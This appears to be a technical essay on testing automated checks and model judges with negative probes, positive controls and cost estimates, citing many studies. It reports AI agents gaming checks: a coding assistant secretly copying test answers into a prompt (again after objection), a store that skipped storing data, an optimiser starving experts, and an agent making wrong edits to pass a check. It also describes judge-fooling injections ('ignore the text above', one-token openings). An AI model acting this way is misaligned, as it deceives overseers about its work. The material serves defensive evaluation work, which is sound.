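Later passes deserve less trust than early ones because the easy tasks have already passed. In the example where the worker can do only 60% of the tasks and α is 23.3%, a pass on the first attempt is right 85% of the time, a pass on the second 43%, and a pass on the fifth less than 1%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in code generation, where false accepts are also more likely on the hard tasks that remain. When the simulation penalized each false accept, further attempts soon did more harm than good. An orchestrator should therefore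 record which attempt passed, and it may do better to ask for help after two or three failures than to let the worker continue.

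## How are probes used when the proxy is a score or a model's judgement?

Many proxies return a number, such as a program's speed or a model's mark out of 100 for the work, instead of a pass or a fail. What a probe must show then depends on how the orchestrator uses the score. If the orchestrator accepts everything above a threshold, wrong work has to score below that threshold. If it keeps the best of several attempts, wrong work has to score below right work by more than the score varies from run to run.

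### A good average can hide a bad ranking

Suppose a model judge grades cleaned customer files, each with the worker's report on what it did. The scores in this table are invented, and each is an average over many runs of the judge.

| Submission | Status | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct file, detailed report | Right | 92 |
| Correct file in another row order, detailed report | Right | 90 |
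| Correct file, one-line report | Right | 78 |
| File with the oldest addresses, detailed report | Wrong | 84 |
| File with 500 customers deleted, detailed report | Wrong | 75 |
| Untouched file, one-line report | Wrong | 30 |
| Empty file, one-line report | Wrong | 3 |

The judge puts 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one right and one wrong submission in the correct order. In the remaining pair, it scores the wrong file, the one with the oldest addresses, above a correct file. A threshold high enough to reject the wrong file would also reject the correct one, and an orchestrator choosing between the two would usually keep the wrong one. The average scores, 87 for right submissions and 48 for wrong ones, don't show this problem.

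Noise can put a wrong file ahead of a correct one even when their average scores are in the right order. Suppose the judge's scores for each file are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the correct file with the one-line report averages 3 points more than the file with 500 missing customers. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, so the wrong file comes out ahead about 24% of the time. Averaging eight runs of each reduces that to about 2%. More runs don't help with the old addresses, because there the averages are in the wrong order.

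Noise also means a worker can pass a threshold by resubmitting the same work. If the pass mark is 80, the file with the missing customers passes about 5% of the time it is scored. A worker that can submit it five times has about a 22% chance of passing at least once. A tester should therefore score every probe and positive control several times before deciding that a gap is real.

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured both problems on SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates. They wanted a gate to compare a new version of the agent with the old one on seven metrics. To measure the noise, they randomly split users into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. A test that treated each conversation turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits,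 because a few heavy users can shift an overall rate. When they instead treated each user as one unit and set the thresholds on half of the splits, the false-alarm rate on the remaining splits was 4.5%.

Their negative probes were defects planted in one half's logs, such as blanked answers. The gate caught a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed turns 80% of the time, but a rise in users having to repeat a request had to reach 18.1 points before the gate caught it as often. A clean result is therefore good evidence about failed turns but weak evidence about repeated requests.

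One of Ren and Ahn's metrics, the share of users who returned within seven days, was higher after a failure (79.1%) than otherwise (60.4%), partly because people came back to redo the request. When Ren and Ahn stopped counting redone requests, the figures became 47.5% and 55.7%, with overlapping intervals. They now require that a metric not improve when an earlier stage of the agent's work gets worse.

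### The store that stored nothing

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to make one faster. Its version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark generated its values from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so the new program kept the seed and recomputed each value on request. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports that Ion Stoica, a co-author of the paper, also told the story at a conference.

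A useful negative probe here is a store that discards every write and recomputes the expected value when asked for it. The simplest version, which returns nothing, would probably not have revealed the problem, because any test that compares the returned value with the expected one rejects it. Whoever builds the probe must therefore first notice that the expected values are predictable.

The fix is to test with unpredictable values. If the benchmark writes a million random values, no short seed can reproduce them, so the store has to keep them. The benchmark must also draw them from a source that the store can't read. Krentsel and colleagues also recommend stating the requirement that nobody had thought to state, that the store must preserve whatever values its users supply. They give another requirement that is easy to leave out, that values survive a crash. A probe for that requirement is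 a store that keeps everything in memory, and to catch it the test has to restart the program between the write and the read.

Scores for speed or efficiency are especially prone to this fault because leaving out work usually improves them. The wrong store would rank first. In another case that Krentsel and colleagues cite, an optimiser had to spread traffic evenly among a model's "experts", the specialised parts that each handle some of its inputs. It improved its balance score by sending some experts no traffic. A tester can build probes for these scores by deleting necessary work, such as the locks that stop two processes from changing the same record at once. The orchestrator should rank only the programs that pass a correctness check, and that check should reject these probes.

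### Probes for research results

In research, the worker often reports a method's score, and the tester wants to know whether the score could be high even if the method had learned nothing. Suppose a worker builds a classifier to predict which customers will cancel. Half of the customers cancel, and the worker reports 80% accuracy on customers set aside for testing.

**Shuffled labels** leave nothing to learn. The tester randomly reassigns the labels ("cancelled" or "stayed") among the customers and reruns the whole procedure. Accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 70%, the procedure is leaking answers. For example, the worker may have started with thousands of columns and kept the 20 that best matched the labels across all customers, including the test customers. With so many columns, some will match even shuffled labels by chance, and choosing those columns raises accuracy on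 the test customers. The tester has to shuffle the labels before the columns are chosen, or the probe will miss this leak.

Repeating the shuffle also shows how much the score varies by chance. If the data contained no real pattern, the true labels would score higher than all of 99 random shuffles at most 1 time in 100. But shuffling does not detect a column that gives away the answer, such as the date the account closed, because it breaks that column's link with the labels too. Accuracy therefore falls to 50% and the evaluation looks sound.

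**Removing a key component** tests whether the score depends on a part the system is supposed to need. If a system answers questions about contracts by first finding the relevant clause, the tester can give it clauses from unrelated contracts instead. The score should drop by more than the noise. This is a negative probe only if the task is impossible without the component. Otherwise the reduced system may be just as good, and an unchanged score is evidence about the method rather than the metric.

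**Test answers copied into the product** are a risk whenever the worker can see the test. One developer's spam classifier, a language model prompted with a few labelled examples, scored about 75%. The developer asked a coding assistant for about ten new and more varied examples. The assistant copied failing test messages into the prompt, and many of those tests then passed. When the developer objected, it did so again in a way that was harder to spot.

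The developer later gave a reconstruction of the request to four models, 20 times each. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Only 2 of the 26 responses with copied messages disclosed the copying. This is one small task with the test set in plain view, so the rates are weak evidence about other work. The developer can make a suitable probe in a minute by pasting the failing messages and their labels into the old prompt. If the score rises, as it almost certainly will, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. The developer can fix this by scoring the classifier on messages that the assistant has never seen. Lorica advises keeping some test cases back in this way, as do Krentsel and colleagues.

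### Probes for model judges

A model judge may give a worker credit for work it only claims to have done. A tester can check for this by submitting the untouched customer file with a confident report that the worker removed 600 duplicates and checked every address. Ideally, the tester submits both the untouched file and a correct one, each once with the confident report and once with a plain report. The verdict should depend only on the file. If the untouched file passes only with the confident report, the judge is relying on the worker's account.

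The judge may also not see enough of the work. Ren and Ahn shortened long reports to save money, and later found that the judge had received only about 6% of a typical report's text. It found about 90% of the shortened reports free of contradictions. When it read 20 of the reports in full, it found only one free of contradictions. Testing the judge on a report with a contradiction planted in the middle would have exposed the problem.

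Judges can also give high scores to submissions that contain no work. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares two answers to each of 805 instructions. The researchers submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every instruction. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It contained a command to ignore the text above and a fake instruction, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. This answer won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. Adding a string of characters found by automated search raised that to 86.5%. The best verified real model won 57.5%.

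That attack took skill and many queries to the judge, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges accept much cruder submissions. They gave each judge a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the answer. They discovered the problem when a model they were training began to produce only openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct. The table shows how often different judges accepted two such openings on a set of general questions.

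| Judge | "Thought process:" accepted | "Solution" accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 22.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These judges are old, and a newer one may do much better, but a few calls are enough to check. The result also depends on the questions. On another set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

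Zhao and colleagues trained the last judge in the table themselves. They kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judge accepted almost none of the ten empty responses they tested, none of which appeared in the added examples. It also agreed well with people on ordinary answers (κ = 0.90), so it had not simply learned to reject more answers. The test covers only empty responses, and detailed wrong answers are a harder case.

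### Telling the judge to look for a weak check

A judge that can run the work doesn't have to rely on the worker's description. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang and colleagues gave a separate critic model the task and access to the worker's files, and told it to run the product and calculate the expected results itself. The critic has to rule out two traps before it marks a requirement as met. One is a mistake it shares with the worker. The other, labelled "PROXY", is "a weaker check a wrong answer could also pass", such as checking only that the program ran. To rule out the second trap, the critic has to imagine a negative probe for each of its own checks.

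Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of this review with seven coding models. On average, the reviews raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. They added at most 25% to the cost. Asking workers to recheck their own finished work changed the share by 0.7 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, often at a higher cost.

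In one task, the worker, MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed it. The worker fixed the pattern and passed the benchmark. In a run without a critic, all 39 of the worker's final tests passed, but its pattern had the same fault and failed the benchmark.

All four reviews used the same warning about weak checks, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect. The gains also don't measure the critic's false-accept rate. When the critic objected, the worker revised its work, and the harness accepted the next version without another review. Two of the reviews gave the critic the worker's full record, including its claims of success, and an instruction to treat those claims as unproven. These reviews did better on Terminal-Bench, but not consistently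 on SWE-bench Verified. An orchestrator could run the confident-report probe on its own critic before deciding whether to show it such claims.

### Combining a judge with a fixed check

A fixed check always applies the same rule, while a judge can assess qualities that are hard to write as a rule. For example, one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks treats prose as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words. A page of short nonsense sentences would pass this check, but a judge would probably reject it. An orchestrator can require work to pass both.

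Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge in this way cannot raise the false-accept rate (α) above the fixed check's own. Call the fixed check F and the judge J. Any wrong work that passes both must have passed F, so:

α(both) = P(F passes and J passes | wrong) ≤ P(F passes | wrong) = α(F)

Right work that F rejects is still rejected, and J may reject more, so the false-reject rate (β) can only stay the same or rise:

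β(both) = P(F fails or J fails | right) ≥ P(F fails | right) = β(F)

The proof holds however good or bad the judge is. An answer like the null model's, which can fool the judge completely, still has to pass the fixed check. If the orchestrator accepts work that passes either the judge or the fixed check, both inequalities reverse, and fooling the judge is enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore blocks this way of combining checks.

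The judge helps to the extent that it catches errors the fixed check misses. Suppose the fixed check passes 20 of 100 wrong files and the judge passes 30. If their errors are independent, about 6 wrong files pass both. If the judge's 30 include all 20 that the fixed check passes, all 20 pass both.

Lowering α or keeping it the same does not guarantee that passed work is more likely to be right. The earlier worker succeeds on 600 of 1,000 tasks, and a fixed check passes 540 of the right results and 93 of the wrong ones, so about 85% of the passed work is right. Suppose a judge then reviews the passed work and accepts all 93 wrong results but rejects half of the right ones, perhaps because their reports are too plain. α, the false-accept rate, stays the same, but only 270 right results pass, and the share of passed work that is right falls to about 74%.

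Only positive controls can reveal that a check rejects correct work, and the people who write the check may not expect this problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults in their checks by hand before they built their mutants. The documentation already mentioned three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. They suggest that people who write checks think about the wrong work they are failing to catch, and rarely about correct work that looks different from what they had in mind.

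## What do negative probes miss?

Negative probes can't show that a proxy rejects correct work, and they reveal that it misses a certain kind of error only if one of the probes contains that kind of error. They also don't help when nobody can tell whether a piece of work is wrong. Positive controls, reviewers and better test inputs each address some of these limitations. They all take effort, though, and for a small job it can be less work to inspect the output directly.

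### Proxies that are too strict

Agents' verifiers reject much correct work, as Zhang and colleagues also found with Veritas. In their main comparison, Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers in the same harness. Averaged over tasks, each model's verifiers rejected between 79% and 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only between 21% and 70% of the correct ones. In an extreme case, GPT-5.1's verifiers for software repairs rejected 93.6% of the wrong repairs and let no attack through, but accepted none of the correct repairs.

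An agent can test its verifier on both right and wrong work and still miss that it rejects some correct work. In the earlier example, the agent's test repairs all happened to meet a condition that the task did not impose. Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. In another case, the task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Two verifiers allowed changes only in certain folders, which did not include the code for 3D charts. The four correct repairs changed that code, so both verifiers rejected them all. The agents' own test repairs had stayed inside the permitted folders and passed.

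More negative probes would not have exposed the mistake, because the verifier rejects any wrong repair that changes the 3D code, whether or not it can detect the actual error.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 verifiers with unjustified conditions, and in eight cases the agent never saw its verifier accept a correct solution. One of the eight had to recognise three office items in a shop's records. Its list of keywords left out "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. Agents often ran out of chances to test because they had 20 runs of the task's environment and also needed them to explore the task. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks in one harness and 98 in another, compared with 4 and 21 at low effort.

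The proposed remedy is to trace each condition for acceptance back to the task, vary whatever the task leaves open, and set aside some runs to test the finished verifier. Yin and colleagues have not tested whether this works. They also chose the 16 verifiers to explain failures, so these cases don't show how common each mistake is.

In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such strictness occurs on 291 tasks from 13 software projects. Each agent received one written requirement, the project's code and a correct reference implementation. It had to write checks for the requirement and inputs to run them on. The researchers then ran the checks on the reference, on a version that broke the requirement, and on at least one other version that satisfied it. They call a set of checks faithful if it rejects the broken version and accepts all the correct ones.

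| Agent | Broken version rejected | Some correct version rejected | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |

Every agent would score 11 to 22 percentage points higher if judged on the broken versions alone. GPT-5.6 Sol would also seem clearly ahead of GLM-5.3, although GLM-5.3's checks were faithful slightly more often.

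A single positive control, the reference, would have revealed only some of these false rejects. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected at least one correct version on 21 tasks but rejected the reference on only 4. For GLM-5.3, the figures were 12 and 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro's checks rejected the reference more often, on 15 of the 23 tasks where they rejected a correct version.

Zhong and colleagues found a way to make varied controls with little extra work. A version that breaks one requirement can serve as a correct version for a check on a neighbouring requirement, as long as it meets that second requirement. In the customer file, the output with the oldest addresses should pass a check that looks only for duplicates, though it is still a negative probe for the proxy as a whole.

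The agents also tended to copy whatever implementation they were given. When the researchers supplied the broken version as the reference, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and the checks rejected the correct implementation on 12% to 41% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 caught the broken version on 33 of the 100 tasks, down from 66. A worker that writes its proxy after finishing the job is in much the same position, with its own output as the reference, so that output isn't a reliable positive control until someone has checked it.

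False rejects can also lead an agent to replace correct work with incorrect work. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly assigned some issues in a project tracker to the current Backend team. The checking program still had an old team's identity built in, so it rejected the assignment. The agent learned only that its work had not passed. It then moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the result.

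In the same study, two agents each resumed 22 unfinished tasks. When a check program determined whether to deliver the result, they delivered correct work on 17 and 16 tasks. When the researchers only asked them to finish the request and preserve what they had already done, with no check, they delivered correct work on 20 and 22. Across the experiment, the programs blocked 17 results, of which 13 were correct. A check that gave reasons for its rejections might have done better, because these agents had no way to tell why their work was rejected.

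### Shortcuts that nobody tried

The repaired proxy for the customer file compares the output with the company's file. All five probes in the earlier table change only the output. But if the worker can also write to the company's file, it could cut that file to ten rows and hand in the same ten, and the proxy would pass them. Someone who reads the proxy and looks for the least work that would satisfy it has a good chance of noticing this. The orchestrator can then compare the output with a copy of the company's file that the worker can't change.

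*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of review in a system that generates test tasks to find where agents fail. (In the paper, "probe" means the whole test task.) A model builds each task, along with a proxy and a reference solution. The system runs the reference solution, which must pass, and then an attempt that does nothing, which must fail. A separate session of the same model then reads the task and the proxy, looking for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers.

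Over 1,451 rounds of building, the two runs rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the candidates that had passed both runs, more than half of them. Its most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. The two runs could not have revealed these shortcuts because neither run takes one. In 323 rounds, some of which also had shortcuts, the proxy did not evaluate the outcome the task asked for.

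These numbers overstate what a good set of probes would miss. An attempt that does nothing is about the weakest possible probe, and hollow or incomplete work might have exposed some of the same faults. The reviewer could also read files but not run anything, so it couldn't confirm that a shortcut worked. An orchestrator that receives a report of a shortcut should run the shortcut as a negative probe, because the gap is real if the proxy passes it.

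A reviewer can also notice when the proxy and the reference solution agree with each other but not with the original task, which the runs can't reveal. In one build, a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines turned into an unrelated code-editing exercise. The reference solution for such an exercise can still pass and an idle attempt can still fail, as they should.

Review misses some errors too. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of the generated environments by hand and found a wrong expected answer in one and an ambiguous output format in five others. For example, some proxies required exact spacing that the instructions never mentioned, so they would reject correct work that was spaced differently.

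### Faults that the proxy never triggers or can't see

A proxy that runs a program can detect only faults that show up with the inputs it supplies and in the results it checks. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) studies how other faults go undetected. Its example is the part of a chat application that rebuilds the conversation on a user's screen from server events, which may arrive twice, late or in the wrong order.

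A version of the program whose only fault was that it no longer discarded repeated events passed all eleven checks in one suite, including two meant for repeated events. A correct version had also passed all eleven, and a version with six deliberate faults had failed eight, which is the usual evidence that a suite works.

A second safeguard in the program hid the fault. It ignored any event whose sequence number was not higher than that of the last event processed, which included every repeated event in the tests. Even without that safeguard, the repeated events would have had no visible effect, because they only wrote the same message to the same place again. The version with six faults had never revealed this gap in the tests because the tests could detect its other faults.

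Xu and Tao added a twelfth check for this fault and froze the suite. Then a reader who knew the system's description and the titles of the checks, but had not seen the test inputs, specified ten new faults. The suite caught five. To find out why it missed the other five, Xu and Tao compared each faulty version with the correct one after every step of every test.

Three of the faults were never triggered. The altered code ran, but on every test input it did the same as the original:

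- One version ignored the difference between capital and small letters in session identifiers, so it would confuse "A1" with "a1". No test used two identifiers that differed only in this way.
- One version let an outdated status replace a final one if both had the same version number. The test used only a lower number.
- One version let an acknowledgement overwrite a more detailed status. No test sent an acknowledgement after the event it acknowledged.

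These versions behave exactly like correct ones on the suite's inputs, so a tester who looked only at those inputs could easily mistake them for equivalent mutants and discard them as harmless.

The other two faults damaged the program's record of the events it had already received. One version failed to record events about the status of a run, and the other kept only the most recent event. The checks missed both faults because they examined only the screen, and the damage didn't change what appeared there. Either fault would have shown up if a test had later repeated an event missing from the record.

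The first three faults need new inputs, because no stricter check on the same inputs could catch a fault that those inputs never trigger. For the other two, a tester can either add inputs or examine the internal record. Xu and Tao added inputs for all five and reused the existing assertions. Before writing the inputs, they recorded which one should expose which fault. All five predictions were correct, and the correct version still passed.

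The repaired suite therefore catches all ten faults, but that doesn't show how well it would catch new ones. The earlier score of five out of ten doesn't show how often the suite catches ordinary errors either, because the reader was trying to defeat it.

New inputs don't always help, because a check's assertions may be too weak. Zhong and colleagues took broken versions that agents' checks had missed and, where possible, reran the checks on inputs known to expose the fault. The checks then caught about two thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses, half of GLM-5.3's, and about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

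Both problems could affect the customer file if the company wants a script it can run every month. If the proxy runs the script on this month's file, in which no customer has two rows with the same date, it can't show how the script handles a tie. The script might also save a list of merged customers for next month's run, and that list could be wrong even though this month's output is right. A tester could examine the list or run the script on files from two consecutive months.

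A reused proxy may also contain an answer that was correct only for the original data. One task used by Ning and colleagues required an agent to leave a garden plot's status unchanged. The plot was "Active" when a model wrote the check, and the check always required "Active". When the plot started out as "Dormant", the check rejected correct work and accepted a wrongful change to "Active". Only 9 of the 172 check programs that had judged every outcome correctly in the original setting made a mistake when the starting data changed, but probes that all start from the same data can't reveal such mistakes. A customer-file proxy that requires exactly 9,400 rows would handle all of this month's probes correctly but fail next month, when the correct number of rows is different.

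### Requirements that nobody can settle

Suppose the company's marketing department wants one row per household, to save postage, while its accounts department wants one row per person. A file that merges a married couple into one row is right for marketing and wrong for accounts. Until somebody decides which department's rule applies, the file can't serve as a negative probe or a positive control.

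The orchestrator can still test the proxy with work that both departments would judge the same way. Both would reject an empty file and accept a correct clean-up of a test file in which everybody lives alone. When the two readings give different results on a real file, the proxy should return a request for a decision instead of a pass or a fail.

Gaps in the instructions seem to be common, at least in generated tasks. The reviewer used by Huang and colleagues reported 255 rounds in which the proxy imposed a requirement missing from the instructions, and 220 in which the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task. When a requirement is clear, people can usually agree on whether work meets it. Two SpecGuardBench researchers independently judged whether implementations met or broke their requirements and agreed on 94.7% of the judgements, though the tasks had already passed several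 filters for clear violations.

Benchmark builders often remove unclear tasks. Ning and colleagues excluded three from one of their analyses, including one where the instruction did not make clear where an event's title ended and a phrase about its attendees began. Yin and colleagues dropped five because the answer key conflicted with the rules about default values. These exclusions are reasonable, since a wrong label would corrupt the measurement, but the published error rates therefore describe tasks with clearer requirements than ordinary work, where an orchestrator can't drop a customer's request for being vague.

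Some requirements will never be precise enough to label most work as right or wrong. If the company wants a friendly letter to its customers, an insulting letter is a sound negative probe, but people will disagree about many letters that are a little stiff. A proxy that rejects the insulting letter may still be no use for judging the others.

### When is probing worth the effort?

Probing costs the same whether the proxy then judges one piece of work or a thousand, so it pays off mainly when the proxy will see a lot of use. The calculation also depends on what an error costs. If the worker succeeds with probability p, a false accept costs L and a false reject costs F, then the proxy's errors cost, on average for each piece of work:

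r = (1 − p)αL + pβF

Suppose that inspecting a piece of work by hand costs I and, for simplicity, finds every error. If preparing and probing the proxy costs C, the proxy becomes cheaper than inspection after

n = C / (I − r)

pieces of work. If r is larger than I, it never does.

For the customer file, suppose the worker succeeds 60% of the time, and the probed proxy accepts 5% of bad files (α) and rejects 10% of good ones (β). Preparing and probing the proxy takes two hours, and inspecting a file takes half an hour. Sorting out a bad mailing takes ten hours, and a wrongly rejected file wastes half an hour of someone's time. The proxy's errors take up an average of 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 hours per file, so by the eighth file the proxy has taken less time overall than inspecting every file. For a single clean-up, the company should inspect the result instead.

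If a bad mailing instead wastes 100 hours, the proxy's errors waste about two hours per file, and inspection takes less time however many files there are. The proxy may still be useful for filtering out bad files before a person looks at them.

The result is also sensitive to α, which the company won't know exactly. Twenty clean probes are compatible with an α of up to 14%. At that rate, even with the ten-hour mailing, the proxy's errors take up 0.59 hours per file, more than the half hour for an inspection. Lowering that bound to 5% requires 59 clean probes, and these have to resemble the worker's real errors.

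Ning and colleagues measured a similar break-even point for replacing a model judge with a check program. Writing the program costs more than a single judgement by the model, but running it costs almost nothing. Counting only model fees, the median program paid for itself after 12 uses with the cheaper of two DeepSeek models and after 10 with the more expensive one. Individual cases ranged from 2 to 36 uses.

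The programs and the model judge also made different errors. On one set of results, many with deliberately planted faults, the programs passed 3.5% of the wrong results and 77.8% of the right ones, while the judge passed 31.7% and 98.6%. If 60% of results were right, the programs' errors would do less total harm than the judge's as long as a false accept was more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a false reject. But the judge was more accurate on results that agents had produced in the ordinary way. Its accuracy, averaged across right and wrong work, was 99.0%, compared with 92.1% for the programs.

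Model fees are often a small part of the total cost. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, agents spent between $0.43 and $1.79 on each set of checks. People's time costs much more, especially the time spent deciding what the task requires and whether a doubtful probe is wrong.

Direct inspection is better than negative probes for work that is short, won't be repeated, or is judged by taste. Reading a one-page letter takes less time than designing probes to test a proxy for letter quality. Direct inspection is also better while a requirement is in dispute, because the inspector can settle the question for that one case.

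Inspection works less well on long outputs such as the customer file, where a person can realistically check only a sample. If 5% of the customers have an old address, checking 30 customers at random will turn up at least one about 79% of the time. If 12 of the 9,400 customers are missing from the output, a random sample of 30 from the company's file will include at least one of them only about 4% of the time, and a sample from the output can't include any. A program that compares the two lists finds all 12. The person's time is better spent on cases the program can't decide, such as whether two similar rows belong to the same customer.
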